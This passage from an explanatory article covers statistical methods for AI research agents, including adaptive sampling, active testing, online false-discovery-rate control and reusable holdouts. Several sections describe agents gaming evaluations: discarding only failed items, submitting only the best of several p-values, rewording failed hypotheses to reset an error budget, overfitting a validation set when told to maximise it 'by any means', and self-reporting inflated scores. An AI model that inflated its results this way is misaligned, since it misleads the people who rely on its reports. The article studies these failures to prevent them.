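Adaptive sampling can also create a false difference when conditions change during the experiment. Suppose an agent compares two equally good prompts on a company's hosted model. Halfway through, the company updates the model, and the pass rate rises from 60% to 70% for both prompts. The agent tested the prompts equally often before the update but gave 90% of the items to prompt A afterwards. Over the whole experiment, prompt A averages 66.4% and prompt B averages 61.7%, because a larger share of A's results come from the updated model.

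Full inverse-probability weighting gives both prompts 65%, their true average over the two periods. The square-root weights correct only part of the problem, leaving a gap of 2.6 points, because they give the second period more weight for A than for B. Hadad and colleagues assume that conditions stay constant, but they note that applying one set of weights directly to the difference between two options may be more robust when conditions change. The agent can also compare the prompts separately before and after the update and combine the two differences, which are both zero here.

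### Simulating the experiment again

After an experiment, people often ask about options that the agent hardly tested because it was looking for the best one. Weighted estimates are least precise for those options. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Cho, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) keeps the unweighted average and uses simulation to work out how far it could be from the true value.

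1. Assume a value for the option's true success rate.
2. Simulate the whole experiment many times with that value and the original sampling rule.
3. Reject the value if the real average would be unusually high or low among the simulated ones.
4. Repeat for other values. The ones that survive form the confidence interval.

The simulation also needs the other options' success rates, which nobody knows exactly. When Cho and colleagues used the estimated rates unadjusted, the test's error rate was up to 12 percentage points too high. They therefore raise these estimates slightly, so that the simulated experiment tends to give the option of interest fewer trials. They prove that this controls the error rate in large samples for several common designs. One such design tries all options equally often and then uses only the leader, so the others' sampling probabilities fall to zero.

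Cho and colleagues reanalysed a 1,000-trial online experiment on the wording of ballot proposals. For the three least popular proposals, their intervals were up to about half as wide as the original ones, while some intervals for popular proposals became slightly wider. Each interval required 200,000 simulated experiments, 1,000 for each of 200 possible values. That is practical if a short program chose what to sample, but a language model that made each choice would have to be run again in every simulation.

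*Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to evaluate the adaptive procedure itself. A team might want to know whether an agent that keeps shifting its budget between recipes gets better results on average than a fixed split. The team can't tell directly from one run, because a second run would follow a different path. The method fits a model of each option's outcomes to the data, runs the procedure repeatedly on that model, and widens the interval around the estimated average to allow for errors in the model. It works even if the procedure is a black box, provided that someone can run the procedure in the simulation and the original data cover all the options well enough.

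### When the agent picks its own test items

AI agents choose experimental conditions unevenly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents plan experiments to identify kinetic mechanisms. Compared with a design that spread its experiments evenly, Gemini 3.1 Pro concentrated its experiments more, chose conditions nearer the extremes, and identified mechanisms more accurately. Such choices suit the search for a mechanism, but the average result over them wouldn't describe typical conditions.

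The same problem arises when an agent chooses test items. Suppose half the items in a pool look hard and half look easy, and a model passes 40% of the hard ones and 80% of the easy ones. Its true pass rate on the pool is 60%, but an agent that picks hard items three times as often as easy ones will observe about 50%.

Active testing, which Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, introduced for expensive labels, corrects this bias. A second model, the surrogate, predicts where the tested model is likely to be wrong. A program then draws items at random, with higher probabilities for likely errors, and a person labels only those items. The weights come from *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021). For the m-th of M labelled items, from a pool of N, the weight is

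v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where q is the item's probability of being the next one drawn. If all remaining items are equally likely, every weight is 1. At the first draw of 100 from a pool of 1,000, a hard item in the example has q = 0.0015 and a weight of 0.70, and an easy one has q = 0.0005 and a weight of 1.90. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the model's average loss on the whole pool. If the agent labels every item, all the weights are 1, because there is nothing left to correct.

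In image-recognition tests by Kossen and colleagues, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler data sets and about half as many on a harder one. The results depended on the surrogate, the model used to choose which items to label. Choosing items by one network's own uncertainty worked worse than random sampling, probably because the network was confident about many of its mistakes. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found that a small language model could guide the testing of one ten times its size, typically reducing estimation error by 25% to 50%. Their approximate 95% intervals for that error contained it only 88% of the time, so the intervals can warn of a large error but can't guarantee a small one.

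*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds predicted labels for the entire pool and uses the expensive labels to correct them. The estimate stays unbiased if the analyst fixes in advance how strongly to rely on the predictions. Tuning that reliance during the test adds a bias that disappears as labels accumulate.

All these methods need a minimum sampling probability. Kossen and colleagues set one directly, and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues mix in a small share of uniform random draws. Without a minimum, an item that the surrogate wrongly predicts to be easy could get an enormous weight on the rare occasions when the program draws it. Later draws can't easily make up for bad early probabilities because, according to *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), the early weights persist and can greatly increase the variance.

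If a language-model agent names the next item itself, the item's sampling probability is unknown, and asking the agent afterwards how likely its choice was doesn't supply it. Instead, the agent can score every item in the pool, and a separate program can turn the scores into probabilities, draw an item, and log the probabilities and the draw. Weights based on those probabilities then correct for the agent's preferences within the pool, but not for an unrepresentative pool, wrong labels, or the favourable benchmark choices that some automated research systems make before testing begins.

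### Subgroups and training data

An agent may sample some known categories in its item pool more heavily than others. If it draws items at random within each category, it can estimate the overall pass rate by weighting each category's pass rate by its share of the pool. When earlier results determine how many items each category gets, the category pass rates are biased, so the agent still needs the sampling probabilities.

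Choosing training data is less risky. Kossen and colleagues note that a biased measure of error can even help during training, because it partly offsets a model's usual tendency to score too well on its training examples. An agent can therefore choose its training data freely, as long as it evaluates the finished model on separate items that played no part in the choice. That evaluation scores the model fairly but doesn't show which data source caused an improvement. To estimate a source's effect, the agent has to assign sources to training runs with known probabilities and weight the results accordingly.

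### Auditing without a sampling plan

An agent that looks for weaknesses may have no sampling probabilities, because it chooses inputs without a fixed rule and changes its approach as it goes. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that, instead of estimating average performance, such an agent can still test whether a failure mode exists. A failure mode here is a sufficiently common group of inputs on which the system falls below a required standard.

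Suppose a system must have a pass rate of at least 80% on every group that makes up at least 5% of all inputs. The null hypothesis is that it meets this standard. At each step the auditor names a group, draws a random input from it and bets on a failure. If the auditor bets as though the pass rate were 60%, a pass multiplies its money by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and a failure by 0.4/0.2 = 2. The bet is fair if the true pass rate is 80%, and the auditor loses on average if the rate is higher. Six failures and four passes turn $1 into $20.25, enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

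The auditor can choose groups for any reason, switch after every result and stop at any time without raising the chance of falsely reporting a failure mode above 5%. It can't handpick single inputs, because the null hypothesis allows individual failures. Rejecting the null hypothesis also doesn't measure how common failures are, or even identify the worst group.

Passing an audit is weaker evidence than failing one. Zhou and colleagues limit the number of attempts, then use a second test to check whether the groups the auditor now picks meet the standard. They prove that no valid test can usefully pass a system before that limit is reached. A pass shows that this auditor didn't find a failure mode, and it supports a claim of general robustness only if the auditor would eventually have found any that existed. In their simulations, auditors that sampled evenly across known groups often passed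 systems that had a failure mode.

They also audited a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but from 58% to 100% of the time depending on the category. An auditor that learned from earlier results concentrated on the weak categories and detected the poor performance with fewer labels than one that sampled evenly.

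### Choosing inputs and discarding outcomes

Every correction in this section depends on the agent choosing what to measure before it sees the outcome. When it does, its chance of picking an item, given what it knew at the time, doesn't depend on whether the model will pass that item, so weighting by that chance is enough to correct for the agent's choices.

Discarding data afterwards breaks this condition. Suppose a model passes 600 of 1,000 items, and the agent reviews the 400 failures and removes 40 as badly worded. The pass rate rises from 60% to 62.5% because the agent looked for badly worded items only among the failures. This is a problem even if all 40 were badly worded. The original sampling probabilities can't correct it. A correction would also need the probabilities that the agent removes a failed item and that it removes a passed one, which are rarely known when the agent decides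 after seeing the answers.

If the log still contains the discarded outcomes, anyone can add them back. If it records only that 40 results are missing, the pass rate on all 1,000 items could be from 60% (if all 40 failed) to 64% (if all 40 passed). Many real improvements to a training recipe are smaller than that range, and if the log doesn't record how many results are missing, even the range is unknown.

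An agent can legitimately remove badly worded items if the removal depends only on their wording. A separate program with no access to any model's answers applies a fixed rule to the wording of all 1,000 items, and the agent uses the same remaining items for every model. The estimate then describes only well-worded items, and the agent should say so. Crashed or timed-out runs also need a rule before testing starts. A model may crash most often on items it would have failed, so dropping those runs could inflate its score. Counting them as failures avoids this bias, but the score then measures correct answers delivered in time.

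## Testing a continuing stream of hypotheses

A research agent that uses each result to choose its next hypothesis has no fixed list of tests to correct for. *Kosmos* (2025) describes an agent that receives a data set and a broad objective, then cycles through data analysis, literature search and generating hypotheses for up to 12 hours. A run executes 42,000 lines of code on average, and nobody knows beforehand how many hypotheses it will test.

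### Two error rates for a long search

The familywise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive among all the tests. To keep it at 5% over 20 tests, an agent can test each hypothesis at 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which is the Bonferroni correction. If the number of tests is unknown, the agent has to divide the 5% into an endless series of shrinking shares. For example, it can give test number t a threshold of 0.05 × 6/(π²t²). The first test gets 0.03 and the thousandth gets 0.00000003, so the agent would miss almost all real effects late in the search.

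Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a different target in 1995. Call each rejected null hypothesis a discovery. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of discoveries that are false:

FDR = average of V / max(R, 1),

where R is the number of discoveries and V is the number of false ones. If no hypothesis in the stream is true, every discovery is false, and the FDR equals the familywise error rate. If the agent finds many real effects, the FDR allows a few errors among them. That suits a long search, where most discoveries lead to a follow-up experiment and one false lead in twenty costs little.

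In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) simulated a stream of 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true. Testing each at 0.05 found 64% of the real effects, or about 128, along with about 90 false ones, for an FDR of 41%. A Bonferroni correction for 2,000 tests would find only about 20% of the real effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks all the p-values once the search is over, would find about 40% at an FDR of 5%.

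### How false discoveries steer later experiments

In a 2026 article in *ERCIM News*, Michael Lindon of Netflix argues that an agent that uses its last result to choose its next experiment can't wait until the end of the search to learn which discoveries to trust. His example is a canary test, where a company sends a software update to a small random group of devices and compares them with the rest. When the test shows a fault, an agent can guess which lines of code caused it, change them and launch another test. Lindon argues that if nobody corrects for the number of tests, false discoveries end up "steering the agent toward hypotheses built on noise". He recommends online FDR control, which decides on each hypothesis as its result arrives and keeps the FDR below its limit throughout.

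Lindon gives no measurements, but a rough calculation shows how false findings could affect follow-up work. Suppose a third of the ideas that follow from a real finding are right, and none of those that follow from a false one are. Then about 20% of follow-up ideas are right if 41% of findings are false, and about 32% are right if 5% of findings are false. Testing each follow-up on fresh data limits the damage, because most of the wrong ones fail. The damage lasts longer in a loop that adopts a false improvement as its new baseline and never tests it again. The FDR counts a false discovery that led to fifty later hypotheses the same as one that led to none.

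### Spending and earning an error budget

Online control began with Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*. The experimenter starts with a small budget of error probability, called alpha-wealth, and decides before each test how much to spend, which sets the test's threshold. That amount is lost if the test finds nothing, but a discovery earns some alpha-wealth back. The spending functions used in clinical trials also treat the error rate as a budget, but a trial can't earn more. Foster and Stine let the experimenter spend more on hypotheses that look promising beforehand.

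Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari's LORD (levels based on recent discovery) fixes the spending rule in advance. The experimenter picks a target FDR α, a starting budget W and a series of fractions γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to at most 1. The threshold for test t is

α_t = γ_t × W + (α − W) × (sum of γ_(t−s) over all earlier discoveries s).

Each discovery adds α − W to the budget, and the agent divides this amount among the following tests in the same proportions as the starting budget.

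Suppose the target is 5%, the starting budget is 0.025 and the fractions are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The formula then reduces to using half of the current budget on each test and adding 0.025 after each discovery. The table shows an agent testing six changes to a training recipe, each on fresh items.

| Test | Budget before | Threshold | p-value | Discovery? | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
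| 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0125 | 0.004 | Yes | 0.0375 |
| 2 | 0.0375 | 0.0188 | 0.30 | No | 0.0188 |
| 3 | 0.0188 | 0.0094 | 0.03 | No | 0.0094 |
| 4 | 0.0094 | 0.0047 | 0.001 | Yes | 0.0297 |
| 5 | 0.0297 | 0.0148 | 0.012 | Yes | 0.0398 |
| 6 | 0.0398 | 0.0199 | 0.60 | No | 0.0199 |

The third change would have been significant in an ordinary test. The fifth passes only because the fourth was a discovery. Otherwise, the threshold for the fifth would have been 0.0023. The order of the tests therefore matters, and the agent has to choose it without looking at the data it will use to test the hypotheses.

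The rule works because a useless change tested at a threshold of 0.01 has a 1% chance of becoming a false discovery. The sum of all the thresholds is therefore an upper estimate of the number of false discoveries. In the table, the thresholds add up to 0.080 and there are three discoveries, so the estimated share of false discoveries is 0.080 / 3, or 2.7%. The thresholds can never add up to more than 0.025 plus 0.025 per discovery, so the estimate can't exceed 5% once the agent has made a discovery.

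Halving the budget is easy to follow, but it shrinks the thresholds too quickly for a long search. After 19 failures in a row, the next threshold would be 0.00000002, a condition statisticians call alpha-death. The fractions that Sargsyan uses, a standard choice for LORD, shrink much more slowly. The threshold at that point would still be 0.00005, although the first would be only 0.0013. In Sargsyan's simulation, with a smaller starting budget, LORD found 29% of the real effects with an FDR of 1.1%. It was stricter than necessary, but it found more than Bonferroni and didn't require knowing the number of tests.

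Later rules waste less of the budget. LORD++ adds back the full 0.05 for every discovery after the first, which would raise the sixth threshold in the table from 0.020 to 0.039. SAFFRON, which *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) compares with both versions of LORD, deducts nothing for a test whose p-value falls below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, it deducts double for the others. If a hypothesis has no real effect behind it, its p-value falls below the cutoff half the time, so the average deduction stays the same. If the effect is real, there is usually no deduction. SAFFRON therefore does best when many of the agent's hypotheses are true and their effects are strong.

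All these guarantees concern an average over many possible runs. Discussing LORD in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016), Javanmard and Montanari warn that the share of discoveries that are false in a single run can be far from its average. A team that will act on one run may want a stricter rule that limits the chance of a high share.

### When the tests depend on one another

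The original proof for LORD requires the p-value of each useless hypothesis to be independent of the others. An agent that compares every new recipe with one stored score for the old recipe breaks this condition. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the guarantee to some kinds of positive dependence between nearby tests. But Xu and Ramdas (2023) point out in *Online multiple testing with e-values* that experimenters often can't know, or check afterwards, how their tests depend on one another.

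Xu and Ramdas's method, e-LOND, works under any dependence. It replaces each p-value with an e-value from a bet against the null hypothesis. If the agent has made D discoveries so far, it sets

α_t = α × γ_t × (D + 1)

and announces a discovery if the e-value is at least 1/α_t. The proof is short. A false discovery at test t makes up at most 1/(D + 1) of all discoveries, and it occurs only if α_t times the e-value is at least 1. Its contribution to the false share is therefore at most α × γ_t times the e-value, which averages no more than α × γ_t if the hypothesis is useless. Adding up over all tests gives at most α. Averages can be added in this way however the tests are related.

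This protection greatly reduces statistical power if the agent has only p-values. A common conversion turns a p-value p into an e-value of 0.5/√p, so 0.004 becomes 7.9. With the fractions from the table, e-LOND's first test requires an e-value of 40, and none of the three discoveries would still count as discoveries. Bets made directly on the data, like the one on shared test items, usually lose less power.

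*e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduced two methods, e-LORD and e-SAFFRON, that found more real effects than e-LOND in simulations. Each e-value must average at most 1 when there is no real effect, given the decisions made before it. Discoveries don't restore any of the error budget, the limited allowance for false discoveries, because if the tests are strongly related, one false discovery makes another more likely. Instead, earlier discoveries reduce how much of the budget each later test uses.

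Even e-LOND isn't valid when an agent picks a hypothesis for looking good in the same data that will test it, because the e-value would then average more than 1 for a useless hypothesis. Repeated use of one data set needs its own methods.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often AI agents make false discoveries when they rely on their own judgement. The agents looked for patterns in the behaviour of other AI models, such as the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The team then checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries. The false discovery rate ranged from about 40% to 95%, depending on the method.

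They then gave the agents half of the queries to search and kept the other half to test the findings. A procedure called e-BH chose among the results. With a 10% limit on the FDR and up to 100 hypotheses, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 1,000, while ten discoveries need at least 100 each. The FDR fell to around the 10% target, and the number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average. On some tasks the FDR stayed above the target, perhaps because the agents had stated some hypotheses too vaguely to test.

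Part of the loss arises because e-BH requires setting a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. The team's method, DISCO, corrects only for the number the agent actually tests. To make this valid, the component that picks hypotheses in the strictest version sees only a rough category for the evidence so far and none of the target model's answers. DISCO made more true discoveries than the comparable methods with the same limit.

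### POPPER: testing one hypothesis in several ways

Many scientific hypotheses are too broad for a single test. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that breaks such a hypothesis into testable consequences. One example is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein.

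1. A design agent proposes a narrower null hypothesis that should hold if ZAP70 has no such role. It sees the names and columns of the available data tables but not their contents.
2. A second model rates how strongly the main null hypothesis implies the narrower one, and POPPER discards weak proposals.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10, for a false-positive rate of 10%, and otherwise designs another test until it reaches a set maximum.

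For ZAP70, a test of physical interactions between proteins gave a p-value of 1.0 and left POPPER with $0.50. A test of whether ZAP70's activity rises and falls with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues gave 0.0088, which raised the total to $2.67. The third test produced no p-value. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave 0.00047 and brought the reported total to $30.78. That total is right if POPPER halved its money after the third test.

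Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling columns of the data so that no hypothesis was true. They used hypotheses from published research in six fields, plus two sets of hypotheses about genes that regulate immune proteins. Each entry in the table gives the false-positive rate, then the power.

| Version | Published research | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
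| POPPER | 10%, 64% | 8%, 58% | 9%, 59% |
| Without the relevance rating | 13%, 61% | 34%, 90% | 30%, 72% |
| Fisher's method in place of e-values | 31%, 74% | 26%, 80% | 17%, 65% |

Fisher's method is the product test from two-stage designs. It assumes that the tests are independent and that their number is fixed in advance. The POPPER results above come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER's false-positive rate was 23% on published research and 78% on interleukin-2, so the formula alone doesn't protect a team whose agent designs or runs bad tests.

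Nine computational biologists, most of them doctoral students or graduates, also tested two interleukin-2 hypotheses each. POPPER worked 9.7 times faster than they did and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. In the slides *POPPER*, Jin (2025), one of the system's developers, reports that POPPER and the biologists each detected six of the nine real effects, and that their false positives differed by one. With only nine true and nine false hypotheses, the comparison could miss a large difference in accuracy.

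POPPER's guarantee rests on three conditions. The easiest to meet is that the decision to stop depends only on the evidence so far.

It is harder to ensure that whenever the main null hypothesis is true, every narrower one is true too. In the ZAP70 example, the tissue test may well not meet this condition. ZAP70 and many interleukin-2 genes are active in immune cells, so both will appear more active in tissues that contain many of these cells, even if neither affects the other. Shuffling the data can also remove this correlation, so false-positive rates measured on shuffled data may understate this kind of error. Three of the developers judged 77% of a sample of proposed tests strongly relevant, while the rating model passed about 85%.

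Each e-value must also be a fair bet given all the information the agents already have. POPPER hides the contents of the tables from the design agent and doesn't reuse raw data from earlier rounds. But the proof also assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data. Several of the tables come from public resources such as the GWAS Catalog, which collects published genetic findings, and a language model's training data probably includes some of those findings. The model could then propose a test whose result was in its training data.

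POPPER limits the chance of accepting any one false hypothesis, but Huang and colleagues caution that this doesn't limit the FDR. If a team gives it 1,000 false hypotheses, it may accept 100, and all of its discoveries will be false. To limit the FDR, the team can put POPPER's final e-values into e-BH or e-LOND. Under e-LOND, with a 10% target and the halving fractions, ZAP70's $30.78 would be enough for a discovery if it came first in the stream, where the threshold is $20, but not if it came second after a failure, where the threshold is $40.

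### What breaks the guarantee

A budget covers only the tests that someone charges to it. Suppose an agent tries five independent analyses of a useless recipe and submits only the lowest p-value, at a threshold of 0.0125. The budget falls by 0.0125, but the chance of a false discovery is 0.061. Sargsyan's software partly prevents this by computing every p-value itself and charging the budget in the same step, which also helps keep a complete record of tests.

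Even perfect accounting for multiple tests fails if the p-values are invalid. Sargsyan first tested five changes to a wine classifier with a common method that treats overlapping slices of one data set as independent. Three changes had p-values below 0.0001 and passed LORD's thresholds. With a valid test on separate data for each change, the lowest p-value was 0.125 and none passed.

Restating a hypothesis after it fails causes a subtler error. If an agent switches from claiming an overall gain to claiming a gain on hard items because the same data look better there, it needs fresh data and must draw on the budget again. A POPPER-style agent with $0.10 left could also escape its losses by slightly rewording its hypothesis and starting again with $1. Five such attempts, each with fresh data and a 10% error rate, have up to a 41% chance of producing a false positive. Madras and colleagues leave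 both reused data and modified hypotheses as open problems for their method.

Several agents can each stay within their own error limit and still produce a mostly false joint report. Suppose twenty agents test only false hypotheses, and each has at most a 5% chance of reporting a discovery. If their tests are independent, the chance that at least one reports a discovery can be as high as 64%, and every discovery in the joint report would be false. If the agents share data, they may all find the same fluke, which a reader could mistake for replication.

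The agents therefore need a common budget that is reduced when a test starts and increased only after a discovery. Ehud Aharoni and Saharon Rosset discuss a version for public databases in *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013). In their "quality preserving database", users fund new samples in exchange for running tests, so the database can serve more users without losing statistical power or control over false discoveries.

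An agent can also follow every rule and still mislead by testing effects that are already established. If it reports nineteen established effects and one false new one, only 5% of its discoveries are false, but its only new claim is wrong. Under LORD, each established effect it confirms also adds to the error budget for testing riskier claims. To prevent this, a team can keep known effects out of the stream, or give new claims a separate error budget that only new discoveries can replenish.

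## Asking many questions of the same data

Many of the methods described so far need fresh data for each new batch or hypothesis. Fresh data can be expensive, so a research agent often checks all its ideas against one holdout, a set of data kept back from the search. The first score is unbiased because the agent built its model without using the holdout. But once the agent uses that score to decide what to try next, its later models depend on the holdout too, and they gradually overfit to its chance features.

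### Patterns in pure noise

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman showed how badly reused data can mislead. He generated 100 rows of random numbers, with 50 columns of predictors and one unrelated column of outcomes. In *Freedman's paradox*, Alexej (2017) repeated the simulation 1,000 times. A regression on all 50 predictors, which predicts the outcome from their weighted sum, gave an average p-value of 0.50, as it should for noise. Alexej then kept only the predictors with individual p-values below 0.25 and fitted a second regression to the same rows, which gave an average p-value of 0.011.

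About a quarter of the useless predictors, 12 or 13 of them, pass the screen by chance. The ones that passed explained 31% of the variation in the outcome, whereas the same number picked at random would explain about 12.5%. If the second regression were run on 100 new rows, its average p-value would return to about 0.50.

### How a holdout wears out

A holdout prevents Freedman's error only if the agent learns little about the holdout. Suppose an agent that knows nothing about the subject submits 100 random answer sheets for a holdout of 1,000 yes/no items. The scores typically differ from 50% by 1.6 points, and the best sheet scores about 54%.

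The agent can get a much higher score on the holdout by combining the sheets. It reverses the answers on every sheet that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote on each item. The combined sheet scores about 60% on the holdout but still 50% on new items. With 1,000 random sheets, the best single sheet scores about 55% on the holdout and the majority vote scores about 79%.

Each score is a weak hint about the holdout's answers, and the vote combines the hints. A research agent doesn't submit random answers, but if it keeps and builds on every change that raises its score, it can accumulate lucky gains in a similar way.

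### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a program called Thresholdout that sits between the analyst, here an AI agent, and the holdout data. The agent has full access to the training data and can ask Thresholdout for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, such as a model's pass rate.

1. The program calculates the average on the training data and on the holdout.
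2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, it returns the training average.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If a model passes 71% of the training items and 69% of the holdout items, the agent sees 71% and learns only that the holdout figure is close. If a model passes 78% and 70%, the agent might see 70.6%, and the budget falls by one. This budget counts overfitted questions, while the error budgets for a stream of hypotheses limit false discoveries. The program also adds noise to the threshold so that the agent can't work out the exact holdout average by finding where the answers switch.

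The noise makes the answers stable, which means that replacing one holdout item would barely change the probability of any answer. For any two holdouts S and S′ that differ in a single item,

P(answer | S) ≤ e^ε × P(answer | S′),

where ε is a small number. This property is called differential privacy, and computer scientists devised it to protect personal records. To overfit, an agent has to exploit the peculiarities of particular items. If it would probably have received the same answers without any given item, it has learned too little about the items to do so. Nothing the agent does with the answers afterwards can weaken this protection. The values of ε for successive answers add up, so the program can limit the total in advance.

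To see how much adding noise helps, suppose the program in the random answer sheet example adds about five points of noise to every score. The table gives the number of sheets the agent needs before its majority vote scores a false 60%.

| Items in the holdout | Sheets needed with exact scores | Sheets needed with noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The number of sheets grows in proportion to n, the number of items, when the scores are exact. Adding noise makes each score less accurate, but the number of sheets then grows roughly in proportion to n².

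Questions fixed in advance use up a holdout far more slowly. With 10,000 observations, an analyst can answer about 1.6 million such questions and have a 95% chance that every answer is within three percentage points of the truth. This number grows exponentially with the number of observations, n. Dwork and colleagues prove that Thresholdout can also answer exponentially many questions when the agent chooses them adaptively, as long as fewer than roughly n² of them are overfitted.

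The proof requires very large holdouts, however. For 1,000 questions, a budget of ten overfitted ones, and a 95% chance that every answer is within ten points, the formula in the proof requires about 17 million holdout items. An agent that used a fresh batch for every question would need about 530 items each time, or 530,000 in all.

Dwork and colleagues therefore used much looser settings in their experiment. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and built a classifier that took a vote of the 500 strongest. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted the holdout, and the reported accuracy was off by no more than about four points. When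 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

### What happens beyond n² questions

In 2014, Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, and separately Thomas Steinke and Ullman, proved limits on any method of this kind. As Dwork and colleagues summarise them, no efficient program can accurately answer more than roughly n² adaptive questions from an adversary who knows the data's true distribution. The proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions. Some programs can answer exponentially many questions, but they take impractically long to run.

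This limit also applies to Thresholdout, because an adversary would soon exhaust the algorithm's budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes the limit as a maximum of "quadratically-many" bad hypotheses.

A research agent needs a holdout because it doesn't know the true distribution. The hardness results therefore rule out a guarantee that covers every possible questioner, but they don't imply that an ordinary search will fail after n² questions. A search can also fail with far fewer. For a holdout of 1,000 items, n² is a million, but the random answer sheets produced a false score of 60% after only 1,100 noisy scores.

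### The Ladder

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many models and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The Ladder shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the scores it shows. Suppose the best score so far is 63% and the margin is one point. A model that scores 63.4% leaves the displayed score at 63%, and one that scores 65.2% changes it to 65%. An agent that submits random answer sheets can therefore rarely tell whether a sheet scored 49% or 51%.

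In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a stricter version on AI research agents. After each submission, the agent learns only whether the model beat its previous best. They limited each run to 50 submissions and seven improvements, and calculated how far the validation score could be from the true score.

The calculation counts the answers the agent could have received. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the first seven improvements can fall in about 14 million different patterns. Given the training data, each pattern leads to one model, so the seventh improvement must be one of at most 14 million models. The margin of error for choosing among N models is

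√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the permitted chance of a larger error. With 5,000 validation items and a total error chance of 5%, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. If the agent saw exact scores, the same argument would give a margin of about 21 points by the fiftieth submission.

The agents, running on Claude Opus, worked on eight tasks that included classifying images, predicting income from census data and training a small language model. They did at least as well with one-bit feedback as with full scores. On the classification tasks, the margins of error were narrow enough to confirm that the best models had improved on earlier ones.

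### Evidence from heavily used test sets

Machine-learning researchers have reused public test sets for years, mostly without any of these protections. Bertran, Roth and Wu cite two 2019 studies, by Benjamin Recht and colleagues and by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, which found less overfitting than the theory allows. Models that did better on the old test sets mostly did better on fresh data too. This is stronger evidence for the models' ranking than for their scores, because the ranking can hold even if every score is too high.

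One explanation is that successful methods are easy to describe. If a few familiar choices specify a method completely, it can't contain much information about the quirks of a test set. Bertran, Roth and Wu checked this by having a second model compress an agent's method into a short prompt. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from the prompt and the training data, without the validation data or the original code. Prompts of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) were largely enough. One language-modelling method still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but did much worse at eight, when the prompt no longer gave the batch size.

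The researchers then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. Fresh agents working from short prompts couldn't reproduce these gains. This reproduction test flagged every overfitted checkpoint, and wrongly flagged 9% of those that weren't overfitted. A team that suspects overfitting could run the same test on its agent's best result.

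Public rankings can also mislead even when nobody has fitted a model to the test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes. They found that a few companies could test many private variants and publish only the best, and that Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The highest score among 27 equally good variants is too high by about twice the typical error of a single score. The 2019 studies are little reassurance here, because readers can't correct for variants that a company hides.

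### Validation gaps in AI research agents

MLE-bench tests AI agents on past competitions from the machine-learning site Kaggle. In 2025, Edan Toledo and colleagues found that agents on this benchmark would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if their final entries had been chosen by test score instead of validation score. These figures overstate the harm from overfitting, because choosing by test score also favours entries that were lucky on the test data.

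Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *AIRA2*. In earlier systems, agents could report their own scores, which bugs sometimes inflated. The random split into training and validation data could also differ between candidates, so a poor solution might win because its split was easy.

AIRA2 uses the same split for every candidate: 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for scoring during the search and 10% for choosing the final entry. A separate program does the scoring, and the agents never see the labels of the two smaller parts. The average entry ranked above 81.5% of the competitors after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72, so longer searches did not make the results worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the "overfitting" in earlier work came from noisy evaluation rather than from agents memorising the data. Noisy evaluation and memorisation both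 inflate the winning score, but limiting the number of questions wouldn't have fixed the bugs or the uneven splits.

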